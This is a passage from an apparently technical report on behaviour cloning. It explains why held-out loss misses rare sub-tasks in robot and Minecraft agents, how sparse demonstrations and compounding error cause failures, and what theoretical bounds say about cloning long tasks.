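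A pause that makes up a small part of each recording can stop a real robot from doing its task. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. The recordings began with a short pause before the person moved. One of the policies, Diffusion Policy, never left its starting position in 96 per cent of its attempts. After Cowling cut the pause out of the recordings, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. The room was darker than in the recordings, and some tests in brighter light suggest that this also contributed to the failures.

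### Why a low loss can hide a missing sub-task

Developers usually check a cloned policy on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings they kept out of training. A good result shows that the policy hasn't merely memorised its training data, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent will complete the task. In the invented example, the base-rate policy and the perfect one also differ in loss by 0.003 per step on held-out recordings.

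In Cowling's experiment, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The ranking is partly unfair because Cowling measured error over different lengths of time for different policies. But SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ were measured over the same time span, and with 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11. SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73 per cent. Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never started moving. Held-out recordings can't reveal this failure, because the person in them always moved eventually.

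Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found much the same with a simulated arm that moves a chess king to a named square. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest early in training, so anyone choosing the version with the lowest loss would have chosen one that never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the robot succeeded 10 per cent of the time.

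This result may not carry over to the formula used here. Both robot studies include policies that learn by repairing deliberately corrupted actions, and Cowling found that the held-out loss of such policies can rise several-fold while their actions get better. Kripner and Straka also compared the actions themselves, which avoids that problem. At one point in training, the average error was 22 to 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8 to 48 per cent.

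For a simulated walking robot, however, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reports that held-out loss tracked reward very well when the policy minimised a logarithmic loss like the one here. With squared error instead, policies with about the same loss could earn quite different rewards. I expect walking to be the easy case, since nearly every step contributes to the result and there is no single moment like the pour. In Minecraft, by contrast, Baker and colleagues found that loss didn't consistently track performance.

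The loss on the rare steps alone is more useful than the average. On the step where the water is poured, the base-rate policy has a loss of 8.0 and the perfect policy has a loss of zero, a difference that almost disappears in the average. False alarms need a separate check, because a policy that always poured would also score perfectly on that step. The measurement will also be rough, because holding back a tenth of the 40 to 80 waterfall recordings from 2021 would leave only about four to eight placements.

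Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, tested a version of this idea on robots. They used a model that understands video to mark the parts of each recording where precision matters, such as the grasp, and measured the error only in those parts. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between this error and success was -0.87, compared with -0.61 for the error averaged over all steps. A perfect measure would score -1, since lower error should mean more success. They also corrected for small timing differences, so the choice of intervals may not explain all of the improvement.

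An agent with low error on the right steps may still fail to reach them because of errors over a long episode. The surest test is to let the agent play and record which sub-tasks it completes. For the waterfall, these records should show whether the agent equipped the bucket, poured the water, poured it where it would fall, and was facing the result when it threw the snowball. Counting how often the agent poured in episodes where it reached a suitable ledge also helps. Cowling likewise recommends reporting separately how often a robot arm starts and how often it succeeds once it has started.

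Kripner and Straka recorded progress by stage. Their robot first learned to touch the king, then to grip and lift it, and finally to place it, and placing was still improving when the longest training runs ended. A single success rate near zero would have hidden the earlier progress. In Minecraft, Milani and colleagues suggest counting right clicks as a simple check, since an agent that never places anything can't have built a house. They warn against training an agent to raise this count, because it could just click a lot.

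These tests need more episodes than people tend to run. An agent that pours water in a quarter of its episodes has about a 6 per cent chance of never pouring any in ten episodes.

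## What a policy can learn from a handful of examples

The same arithmetic applies to the demonstrations, because a small set can miss things that people do. Suppose 5 per cent of players level the ground before building a house, because the only free site near the village is on a slope. A set of 60 demonstrations then contains three examples of levelling on average, but it has a 4.6 per cent chance ($0.95^{60}$) of containing none and a 19 per cent chance of containing at most one.

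Nearly every complete waterfall recording includes a pour, so this kind of bad luck can't explain the missing waterfall. It matters much more for the house. If the 60 demonstrations divide evenly among the four types of village, something that one player in 20 does in a desert village has a 46 per cent chance of being missing from all 15 desert recordings. There are also many such behaviours. If 20 unrelated habits each turn up in 5 per cent of demonstrations, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them appears in none of the 60 recordings.

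The 778 house demonstrations from 2022 would contain about 39 examples of levelling the ground. But there would still be a 46 per cent chance that none of them showed something that one player in a thousand does. A larger set of recordings would have the same problem with rarer behaviours.

### Missing mass

Statisticians use the term *missing mass* for the total probability of all the situations that never came up in a sample:

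$$m_0 = \sum_x \nu(x)\,\mathbf{1}[n_x = 0]$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$, $n_x$ is the number of times it occurs in the sample, and $\mathbf{1}[n_x=0]$ is 1 if it never occurs and 0 otherwise. With $N$ independent samples, situation $x$ adds $\nu(x)(1-\nu(x))^N$ to the missing mass on average. This is largest when $\nu(x)$ is about $1/N$, because more common situations almost always appear in the sample and much rarer ones each add very little. No single situation adds more than $0.37/N$ on average, so the missing mass is only large when there are many different situations.

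Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this to limit how badly a cloned policy can do. Their policy is an idealised one. If a situation occurred at the same step of some demonstration, the policy takes the demonstrator's action, and otherwise it does something arbitrary. It can therefore go wrong only in situations that no demonstration contains, and the average probability of meeting one at a given step is at most $\frac{4}{9}|S|/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations. They then apply an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. A policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step loses at most $\epsilon H^2$ of reward in an episode of $H$ steps, because it has $H$ chances to make a mistake and a mistake can spoil at most $H$ steps. Together, these give

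$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\le\; \min\left\{H,\ \frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\}$$

where $J$ is the average total reward, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the datasets that the demonstrator might have produced.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations, independent demonstrations, a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation at the same step, and a reward that the learner never sees and that lies between 0 and 1 at every step. For demonstrators whose actions vary, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra factor of $\log N$. They also show that for some tasks no method of learning from $N$ demonstrations can do better by more than a constant factor, so the limit in those tasks comes from the data rather than from cloning.

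The bound doesn't give a useful number for the house. With 60 demonstrations of 7,820 steps, the second term is larger than $H$ even if $|S|$ is 1, so the bound implies only that the agent can't lose more than all of the reward. The same is true with 778 demonstrations. The form of the expression is still useful, because in it the error falls in proportion to $1/N$ but grows with the number of different situations.

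Unlike the idealised policy, a real network can generalise, so it may cope with a wall one block to the left of any wall in the recordings. But a network may well fail to learn from a single example, which is all the idealised policy needs.

The gaps in the data that matter most are in situations the agent can't avoid. If nobody in the recordings built a domed roof, that does no harm, because the agent can build a flat one. But the agent can't choose whether the ground slopes, and if no recording shows a slope, it has nothing to copy.

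### Ten tasks with 46 to 5 demonstrations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested how a network performs when some tasks have many demonstrations and others have only a handful. They used a simulated robot arm and miniVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Starting from a network already trained on other tasks in the same simulator, they trained one copy on 38 to 47 demonstrations of each of ten tasks. For another copy, they kept all 46 demonstrations of one task and cut the others to between 28 and 5. Each copy attempted each task 90 times.

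*Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a rerun with the same network, tasks and numbers of demonstrations. The table gives the success rates from both studies, first with the full data and then with the reduced data.

| Task | Demonstrations | Success in the first study (%) | Success in the rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
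| Bowl beside the plate, onto the plate | 46 → 46 | 78.9 → 56.7 | 56.6 → 68.4 |
| Bowl beside the cookie box, onto the plate | 47 → 28 | 78.9 → 60.0 | 78.2 → 49.6 |
| Bowl on the cookie box, onto the plate | 45 → 19 | 63.3 → 45.6 | 72.7 → 62.2 |
| Ketchup into the basket | 42 → 15 | 67.8 → 56.7 | 50.3 → 55.2 |
| Alphabet soup into the basket | 47 → 11 | 68.9 → 14.4 | 66.3 → 46.7 |
| Plate to the front of the stove | 39 → 9 | 28.9 → 25.6 | 58.5 → 40.5 |
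| Bowl onto the cabinet | 47 → 8 | 52.2 → 0.0 | 54.6 → 36.7 |
| Cream cheese into the bowl | 39 → 7 | 41.1 → 2.2 | 48.3 → 10.5 |
| Wine bottle onto the cabinet | 45 → 6 | 30.0 → 4.4 | 56.4 → 38.1 |
| Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 → 5 | 11.1 → 0.0 | 26.2 → 0.0 |

In the first study, average success fell from 52 to 26.5 per cent. Success at putting the bowl on the cabinet fell from 52.2 per cent to zero when its demonstrations were cut from 47 to 8. In the rerun, however, the policy succeeded at this task 36.7 per cent of the time with the same 8 demonstrations, and average success fell less, from about 57 to 40.8 per cent. It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Both studies support the claim that policies do worse on tasks with few demonstrations, but neither reliably shows how many are enough. Even within the first study, the policy succeeded four times as often with the ketchup,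 which had 15 demonstrations, as with the soup, which had 11, although both go into the same basket.

Success on the best-covered task also fell in the first study, from 78.9 to 56.7 per cent, though the task kept all of its own demonstrations. This is probably because the next two tasks also involve putting a bowl on a plate, so the demonstrations of that skill fell from 138 to 93. The network may also have trained for less time, as it did in the rerun, where it received 34,622 updates on the reduced data and 100,738 on the full data. But in the rerun, success on the best-covered task rose by 12 points when the other tasks lost data. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks had been interfering with each other. So it is unclear whether demonstrations of other tasks help or hurt a task that has enough of its own.

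### Where the attempts failed

Zhu and colleagues also classified failures on the seven scarcest tasks. They counted a failure as an *approach* failure if the gripper never got close to the object, and as an *execution* failure if it got close but didn't finish the task. With the reduced data, approach failures became 4.0 times as likely, and execution failures became 1.6 times as likely among attempts that got close. The researchers concluded that scarce data mainly damages the policy's spatial reasoning, or its ability to tell where the object is relative to the arm.

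I don't think these ratios support that conclusion very well. Approach rarely failed with the full data, so a modest number of extra failures produces a large ratio. For the soup, approach failures rose from 2 in 90 attempts to 29, a 15-fold increase. Execution on the wine rack already failed 88 per cent of the time, so its failure rate couldn't have doubled. Averaged over the seven tasks, approach failures rose from 13 to 44 per cent and execution failures from 51 to 81 per cent, which is almost the same increase in percentage points.

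When the arm fails to reach an object, we can't tell what the policy has learned about the rest of the task. In 93 per cent of attempts to put the bowl on the cabinet, the arm never reached the bowl, even though the reduced data contained 93 demonstrations of picking up a bowl in other tasks.

### Repeating the rare recordings, and varying them

An obvious response is to use the rare recordings more often in training. Zhu and colleagues tried this by drawing recordings of task $j$ with probability

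$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}$$

where $n_j$ is the task's number of demonstrations. At $q=1$ nothing changes, and at $q=0$ every task would come up equally often. Average success was 26.5 per cent without resampling, 25.1 per cent at both $q=0.75$ and $q=0.5$, and 27.1 per cent at $q=0.25$. These differences are small enough to be noise.

At $q=0.25$, the wine-rack task makes up 7.9 per cent of training instead of 3.2 per cent, but the network still sees the same five recordings. Resampling increases their weight in the loss, which could help with an action that is rare within demonstrations. It can't show the bottle in a new place. (The test stopped short of equal sampling, and an average over ten tasks could hide gains on some of them and losses on others.)

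Adding variation worked better. The team's method, *Approaching-Phase Augmentation*, takes the approach from a demonstration of a common task, replaces the object with one from a rare task, and renders the scene again. For example, the arm reaches for a wine bottle where the original scene had a bowl. The new clip ends before the grasp, so the bottle's different shape and weight don't matter. The instruction for the new clip is to approach the bottle, and the team reworded the instructions for the original recordings to match, with approaching the object as the first step and the rest of the task as the second.

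With six new clips per task, average success rose from 26.5 to 36.1 per cent. Three clips gave 28.8 per cent and nine gave 32.0 per cent, perhaps because too many clips that stop at the object skew the training data. Neither half of the method worked alone: success was 26.9 per cent with the clips but no rewording, and 26.0 per cent with the rewording but no clips. On a real robot arm, with 4 to 20 demonstrations for each of six tasks, success rose from 39.1 to 54.1 per cent.

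Here too, Chen and colleagues got weaker results in their rerun. The method produced a gain of only 4 points, and success at putting the wine bottle on the cabinet fell from 38.1 to 20.9 per cent.

### Falling back on the common action

A policy that hasn't learned a rare task still has to do something at every step. Chen and colleagues set up a small experiment to see what it does. Two objects stood on either side of a container, and the arm had to put one of them in, depending on the instruction. Recordings for one object outnumbered those for the other by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 to 1. The team then asked for the rarer object and calculated

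$$\text{HPS} = \frac{P_H}{P_H + P_T}$$

where $P_H$ is the probability that the policy gives to moving towards the common object and $P_T$ is the probability for the rare one. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

As the recordings became more unevenly split between the objects, the score rose and the arm set off towards the wrong object more often. Hiding the relevant parts of the picture shifted the probabilities further towards the common object. The preference switched sides when the team swapped which object was common, so it wasn't just a tendency to move left or right.

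The formula $k/n$ from the loss example predicts this behaviour. At 20 to 1, a policy that can't tell which of the two tasks it faces should give the common object a probability of 95 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause is imbalance or scarcity, though, because the team kept the number of common recordings fixed and removed rare ones, which increased both. Adding common recordings to a fixed set of rare ones would increase only the imbalance.

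In Minecraft, this kind of fallback could look like competent play. An agent trained on too few desert recordings might build part of a plains-style house in a desert village. The cloned VPT agents that chopped down trees instead of looking for a cave may have been doing something similar.

Chen and colleagues tried to counteract the fallback during training. Their policy predicts the action twice, once from the whole picture and once with the most relevant tenth hidden. Their method then subtracts 0.3 times the second prediction from the first and trains the policy to make the result match the demonstrator's action. This is meant to favour actions that depend on the hidden evidence. The extra loss term has more weight for rarer tasks and none for the most common one.

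Average success on the ten tasks rose from 40.8 to 53.0 per cent. I leave out the paper's results for a second network because its table labels them "synthetic". On two real robot arms, the first network averaged 25.7 and 26.0 per cent with this method, against 17.3 and 19.3 per cent with Approaching-Phase Augmentation.

Ketchup, with 15 demonstrations, gained 28 points, while the tasks with 8, 7 and 5 demonstrations gained only 2 or 3 points each and the task with 6 gained 16. If fallback were the main reason that the rarest tasks fail, those tasks should have gained the most. The best-covered task also gained almost 12 points, although the extra term had no weight for it. The method seems to help the network use its recordings better in general, but it doesn't make up for having almost none.

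### More situations or more recordings of each

Someone with time for a fixed number of recordings can record a few situations many times or many situations a few times. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a test of this choice with over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 attempts by real robots. In one part, people recorded two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in 32 places, with a different object and up to 120 demonstrations in each. The researchers trained policies on subsets of these recordings and tested them in eight new places with new objects.

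Results kept improving as places were added, but more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at 50 demonstrations per place. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as $\beta X^{\alpha}$, where $X$ is the number of places and $\alpha$ is negative, although the fit is based on only six points. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 places succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of attempts at four tasks in places not used in training.

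These policies started from a vision network already trained on a large collection of images. Without that earlier training, the score on the pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03, so varied recordings alone would not have been enough.

A policy's performance can level off before the policy has learned all it can from its demonstrations. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) suggests that two of its policies may have levelled off, after 25 and 100 demonstrations, because they had too little training for the larger datasets. In *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026), however, policies trained on a single camera angle levelled off as demonstrations increased from 10 to 640, while policies trained on several angles kept improving. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), extra demonstrations of a single task sometimes lowered success.

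The kind of variety matters. When *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) added scenes containing the same object, success in new scenes rose by 31 or 36.5 points, depending on the training method. With new objects, both methods at first did worse than the starting policy, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew.

Recording a wider variety of people is less certain to help. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that it can hurt, because people work at different speeds and the policy has to learn several speeds for the same movement. *EgoVerse* (2026) found that more demonstrators helped, but varied scenes helped more reliably.

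For the house task, this suggests recording houses on more kinds of site rather than more houses on similar ground. The 2022 instructions instead encouraged variety in style. When two players build different roofs on the same site, their demonstrations show the policy two ways to act in that situation but not how to act in a new one.

The 778 house demonstrations from 2022 included about 195 for each village type, if they were spread evenly. That is almost four times the 50 at which the robot policies levelled off, but the cloned baseline still built poorly. Building a house takes far longer than pouring a glass of water, and even within one village type, the slope, the trees, the neighbouring houses and the state of the half-built walls vary. 195 recordings can't cover many combinations of these.

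When there is time for only a few more recordings, the policy's failures can show which situations to record. *DISEIL* (2026) describes a method that groups these failures by type and spreads new demonstrations across the groups, instead of repeatedly correcting similar failures. With 20 extra demonstrations, the method had the highest or joint-highest average success in all ten settings tested. In the three settings tested with different numbers of extra demonstrations, its lead was largest with only ten.

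## How distribution shift keeps the agent from the rare sub-task

Recording new demonstrations where a policy fails is useful because the policy's own mistakes lead it into situations that people rarely reach. Suppose a cloned agent is laying the bottom row of a wall, which should be five blocks long. It places two blocks correctly, but then turns the camera slightly too far and places the third one space in front of the row. The next picture shows a gap in the wall with a stray block beside it. No demonstrator left that gap, so the recordings contain no example of what to do next.

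The network still produces an action, based on whatever familiar pictures this one resembles. It may treat the gap as a deliberate doorway and carry on past it. Or it may treat the row as an ordinary unfinished one and place the next block. Minecraft players have to place each block against an existing one, so if the camera is pointing at the stray block, the fourth block will attach to that and land out of line too. The wall then looks even less like anything in the recordings, which makes further mistakes more likely, a process called *compounding error*.

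A person would fix the wall in a few seconds, but the recordings contain few such repairs for the policy to copy.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

The problem is about as old as behaviour cloning. Pomerleau's 1989 paper *ALVINN* described a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained this first version on computer-generated pictures of roads instead of a person's driving. There were 1,200 pictures, each labelled with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. They showed roads from many positions and angles, so the network saw many cases where the van was off centre. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre a second.

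Pomerleau hoped to train later versions of his driving network on real pictures while a person drove. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to be shown how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. By 1991 he had built such a system. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that a person steers down the middle of the road, so the network is never shown a situation that calls for recovery, but it will occasionally stray when it drives by itself.

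Pomerleau used software to create the missing situations. It shifted each camera picture seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres from its real position. It also corrected the driver's steering direction to suit each shifted picture. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a slightly different version, which also rotated the pictures by up to six degrees and chose the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. With these extra pictures, the network learned a road from about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

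Long straight roads caused a different problem, because many similar pictures in a row could make the network forget how to handle curves. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 training pictures. In the 1991 version, each batch of 15 new pictures replaced the ten on which the network's error was lowest, plus five chosen at random. Easy pictures therefore left the pool quickly, while difficult ones tended to stay and influenced training more. The random replacements kept the pool from filling with pictures of moments when the driver had steered badly.

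These papers give no results for a network trained without the shifted pictures, so they don't measure how much the artificial recoveries helped. The method also covered only changes in the van's position, not other situations such as a passing car. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* reports that a typical four-minute training run contained few if any passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared.

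This kind of correction is harder to apply to building a wall. Simple geometry gives the right steering direction when a van is half a metre too far left, but fixing a misplaced block takes a whole sequence of actions, which shifting the picture doesn't provide. Shifted pictures might help an agent correct its aim before it places a block, but they can't show it how to remove one.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of the episode

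*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved an upper bound on the damage from compounding error. The previous section used this bound. Its derivation is short and shows where the damage comes from.

Let an episode have $H$ steps, each worth at most 1 point of reward. Assume the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$ in a situation the demonstrator would reach, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the episode.

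Until its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, nothing in the data limits how badly it behaves. In the worst case it loses every point from step $t$ to the end, which is $H-t+1$ points. Adding up the possibilities gives

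$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon H^2$$

Take a policy that makes a mistake on one step in 10,000, so $\epsilon = 0.0001$, and an episode of 3,000 steps. That comes to 0.3 expected mistakes per episode in familiar situations. The cost depends on what happens after a mistake:

| After a mistake, the agent ... | Expected number of affected steps |
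|---|---|
| is back on track at the next step | 0.3 |
| needs 20 steps (one second) to recover | about 6 |
| never recovers, with mistakes equally likely at every step | about 408 |
| never recovers, with all the risk at the very first step | 900 |

In the last row, the loss is the full $\epsilon H^2$, because the agent goes wrong immediately in 30 per cent of episodes and loses all 3,000 steps in each. The same error rate can therefore lead to a loss of less than one step or almost a third of the episode, depending on the agent's ability to recover. Rajaraman and colleagues likewise describe the quadratic factor as an inability to get back on track.

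A test on held-out demonstrations can't distinguish between the rows of this table. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) states the bound with $\epsilon$ measured in the expert's situations, which are also the situations in held-out recordings. Such a test measures how often the agent leaves the demonstrated path, but not what it does afterwards.

Ross and Bagnell ruled out two ordinary training problems as the cause of steering failures in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. The network wasn't too small, because even a very simple policy could drive well. The policy also hadn't just memorised its examples, because its error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data.

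In Minecraft, $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret because the derivation counts every departure from the demonstrator's action as a mistake, even though many departures are harmless. For example, two players on the same hillside may reasonably walk in different directions. The bound is therefore best read as a warning about the few harmful departures.

### Why late and delicate sub-tasks suffer most

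Small errors matter little when the agent is walking. If it turns a little too far to the left on a hillside, it sees another piece of hillside, and the recordings contain tens of thousands of steps of people crossing hillsides. It may reach a different place from the one the player chose, but its surroundings still resemble those in the recordings. This is probably one reason the 2022 agents could find their way around while so many of them failed to build.

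A house gives the agent much less room for error. If a house takes 100 block placements, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the agent places every block correctly in $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, of houses. At 0.95 this falls to 0.6 per cent. To finish nine houses in ten without a fault, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent per placement.

Each placement also takes many steps of walking, turning and aiming. In the house demonstrations from 2022, players clicked the right mouse button about once every 43 steps. If every click is a placement, an agent that must succeed at 99% of placements can make only one placement-ruining error in about 4,300 steps.

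If the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten misplaced blocks, the share of faultless houses rises from 37 to 90 per cent when each placement succeeds with probability 0.99, and from 0.6 to 61 per cent when that probability is 0.95. An agent that misplaces one block in 20 but fixes most of its mistakes would therefore finish more faultless houses than one that misplaces one in 100 and fixes none.

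The calculation is only a rough guide. Judges would be unlikely to reject a house for one block out of line. But successes aren't really independent either, because a misplaced block makes the next placement harder. An agent may also place 40 blocks quite well and then get stuck when it meets something unfamiliar, which is worse than making a few scattered mistakes.

Making the waterfall takes only one well-aimed pour, but the agent has to walk a long way first. Suppose the pour is due a minute into the episode, after 1,200 steps. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of getting into trouble it can't escape, such as falling into a ravine, it reaches that point in only 30 per cent of episodes. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it gets there in 89 per cent. Even then, it may be standing on a ledge that no player chose, and the 40 to 80 waterfall recordings from 2021 contain few comparable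 moments. The agent can fail at the rare sub-task because it seldom gets there, because it doesn't recognise when to pour, or both.

An agent that gets stuck early may also have later skills that it almost never shows. The diamond-hunting agents of Kanervisto and colleagues had to make a crafting table, then a wooden pickaxe, and then use the pickaxe to collect stone. Their agent for the first round of the competition got a wooden pickaxe in half of the games in which it had made a table. Their second-round agent did so in only a fifth. Once it had the pickaxe, though, the second agent was more reliable at collecting stone and making a stone pickaxe. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest that it could have scored higher overall if it had learned to make the wooden one. How often it finished with stone therefore understated its ability to mine.

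To separate these explanations for the waterfall, testers could replay a player's recording up to the step before the pour and then let the policy take over. If the policy pours there but seldom pours in its own episodes, it has learned the action, and distribution shift keeps it from reaching the right situation. If it doesn't pour even from the player's ledge, the problem is what it learned from the recordings, and helping it reach more ledges won't be enough.

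Recovery is still a problem for robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, list it among the field's fundamental challenges and note that a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan can't continue. The cause can also be hard to find. In their example, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have misjudged the cup's position, chosen a bad grasp or moved too late, and you can't tell which from the missed grasp alone. A cloned builder has the same difficulty working out why there is a gap in its wall.

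### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Behaviour cloning does not always fail on long tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra show that cloning with the logarithmic loss used throughout this report can avoid the quadratic penalty under certain conditions.

A simplified version of their argument starts by adding up the penalties over an episode instead of averaging them. Each penalty is a negative logarithm, so if the penalties in an episode add up to $\ell$, a policy that samples its actions has a probability of $e^{-\ell}$ of choosing the demonstrator's action at every single step. Suppose that the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and $R$, and that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Departing from the demonstrated path can then cost at most $R$, so

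$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; R\,(1-e^{-\ell}) \;\le\; R\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is now the average total penalty on the demonstrator's episodes. At $\ell = 0.3$, for example, the policy loses at most 26 per cent of $R$.

This doesn't yet remove the effect of the episode's length, because a longer episode has more penalties to add up. But a longer episode also supplies more steps to learn from. If a single rule covers every step, then for a fixed number of demonstrations the penalty per step can fall as fast as the number of steps rises. Foster, Block and Misra show that the expected loss is then at most of the order of

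$$R\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the network could represent. The length of the episode doesn't appear. If every step can earn a point, $R$ itself grows with the length, but the loss then grows only in proportion to $H$ and not to $H^2$. In their experiments, which included a simulated walking robot and Atari, the shortfall in reward didn't grow with the length of the episode.

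Building a house meets some of the conditions. Ordinary cloning already uses the logarithmic loss and applies the same network at every step. The reward can also have a fixed range however many steps the house takes, since judges score the house as a whole and don't award a point for every step.

The result also requires that the network can represent the demonstrator's rule, and the building tasks don't meet this requirement. A player remembers which wall comes next and whether the water is already in place. The 2021 baseline had no memory, so it could not have acted on this information, whatever its weights. A network with memory and access to the item list comes closer to meeting the requirement, but it still has no information about what sort of house the player had in mind.

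Human players also vary in what they do, from one another and from one attempt to the next. Foster, Block and Misra have a result for such demonstrators, but in general the error then falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recordings. Ten times as many recordings would cut the error to about a third instead of a tenth.

The number of demonstrations is an even bigger obstacle. A small network with a million two-valued weights can represent up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 693,000. Dividing by 60 demonstrations gives about 11,550, when the worst possible loss is 1. With the 778 house demonstrations from 2022, the figure is still about 890. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee success with so few houses, though cloning could still succeed, because real networks generalise far better than this kind of counting suggests.

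The result means that a long task doesn't by itself make a cloned policy fail. A very well-trained policy could build for thousands of steps without drifting. But an agent trained on a few dozen recordings, with no memory and no examples of repairs, is still at risk of drifting before it finishes the house.

### Small aiming errors

A policy can match the demonstrator's key presses exactly, but a camera angle can take any value, so the policy's angle will nearly always be slightly off. The argument about choosing the same action as the demonstrator at every step then no longer applies, and the outcome depends on whether small errors shrink or grow.

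Suppose that the policy adds an error of size $\delta$ at every step, and that the game and the policy's later corrections together multiply the existing error by $\lambda$:

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + \delta$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.01$ degrees and the agent starts with no error. If it removes a tenth of its error at each step ($\lambda = 0.9$), the total never exceeds 0.1 degrees. If it corrects nothing ($\lambda = 1$), the error reaches 1 degree after 100 steps. If each error makes the next action slightly worse ($\lambda = 1.05$), the error reaches 26 degrees in the same 100 steps. A small change in how the policy reacts to its own errors therefore matters far more than a small change in the size of those errors. A player watching the screen corrects their aim without thinking, which keeps $\lambda$ below 1. But if the recordings contain few badly aimed views, a cloned policy has few examples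 of those corrections to learn from.

Many Minecraft agents avoid continuous angles by choosing from a short list of camera movements. This makes exact matches possible again but makes aim coarser. Kanervisto and colleagues' agent turned the camera two degrees per step and repeated every action for four steps, so each turn moved the view by eight degrees. At a distance of four blocks, that shifts the point of aim by more than half a block. This didn't much hinder chopping trees and digging, but it would make a straight wall difficult to lay.

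### Predicting several actions at once

Another way to limit compounding error is to have the policy predict several actions at once and carry them all out before observing the game again. With runs of 10 actions, a 3,000-step episode contains 300 decisions instead of 3,000. This gives the agent fewer chances to react badly to an image its own actions produced, though it won't necessarily make a tenth as many mistakes, because predicting ten actions correctly is harder than predicting one.

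Committing to a direction for a second or two can also prevent dithering, because it gives the agent fewer chances to switch. At a fork in the road, the 1989 version of ALVINN sometimes strongly supported two very different directions. Pomerleau found that the chosen direction often swung back and forth between them, so the van followed neither road properly.

A policy without memory that imitates a player who stands still for three seconds before pouring the waterfall can give the pour a probability of only 1 in 60 at each step. Predicting the next 60 actions together helps because the pour falls somewhere in that run, wherever in the pause the run starts. The policy can then be almost certain that a pour is coming without knowing the exact step. This only works if the policy chooses the run as a whole. If it draws each of the 60 actions separately, it may pour several times or not at all.

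The drawback of a long run is that the agent ignores new observations until the run ends. Gao and colleagues describe the same trade-off in robots that carry out one sequence of actions while calculating the next, where someone has to decide when a new observation should replace the old plan. In Minecraft, the replayed house from KAIROS was the extreme case, because the whole building was a single run and the agent did not react to sloping ground. UniTeam's agent was less extreme, following one recording for up to 128 steps at a time. A long run suits the pour, where the actions are predictable, but the agent probably needs a new observation before laying each block.

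### Cues that predict the action without causing it

Distribution shift can also hurt an agent in situations that look familiar. A policy learns to use any cue that helps predict the demonstrator's action, including cues unrelated to the demonstrator's reasons. Such a cue may be reliable in the recordings but mislead the agent once it acts for itself.

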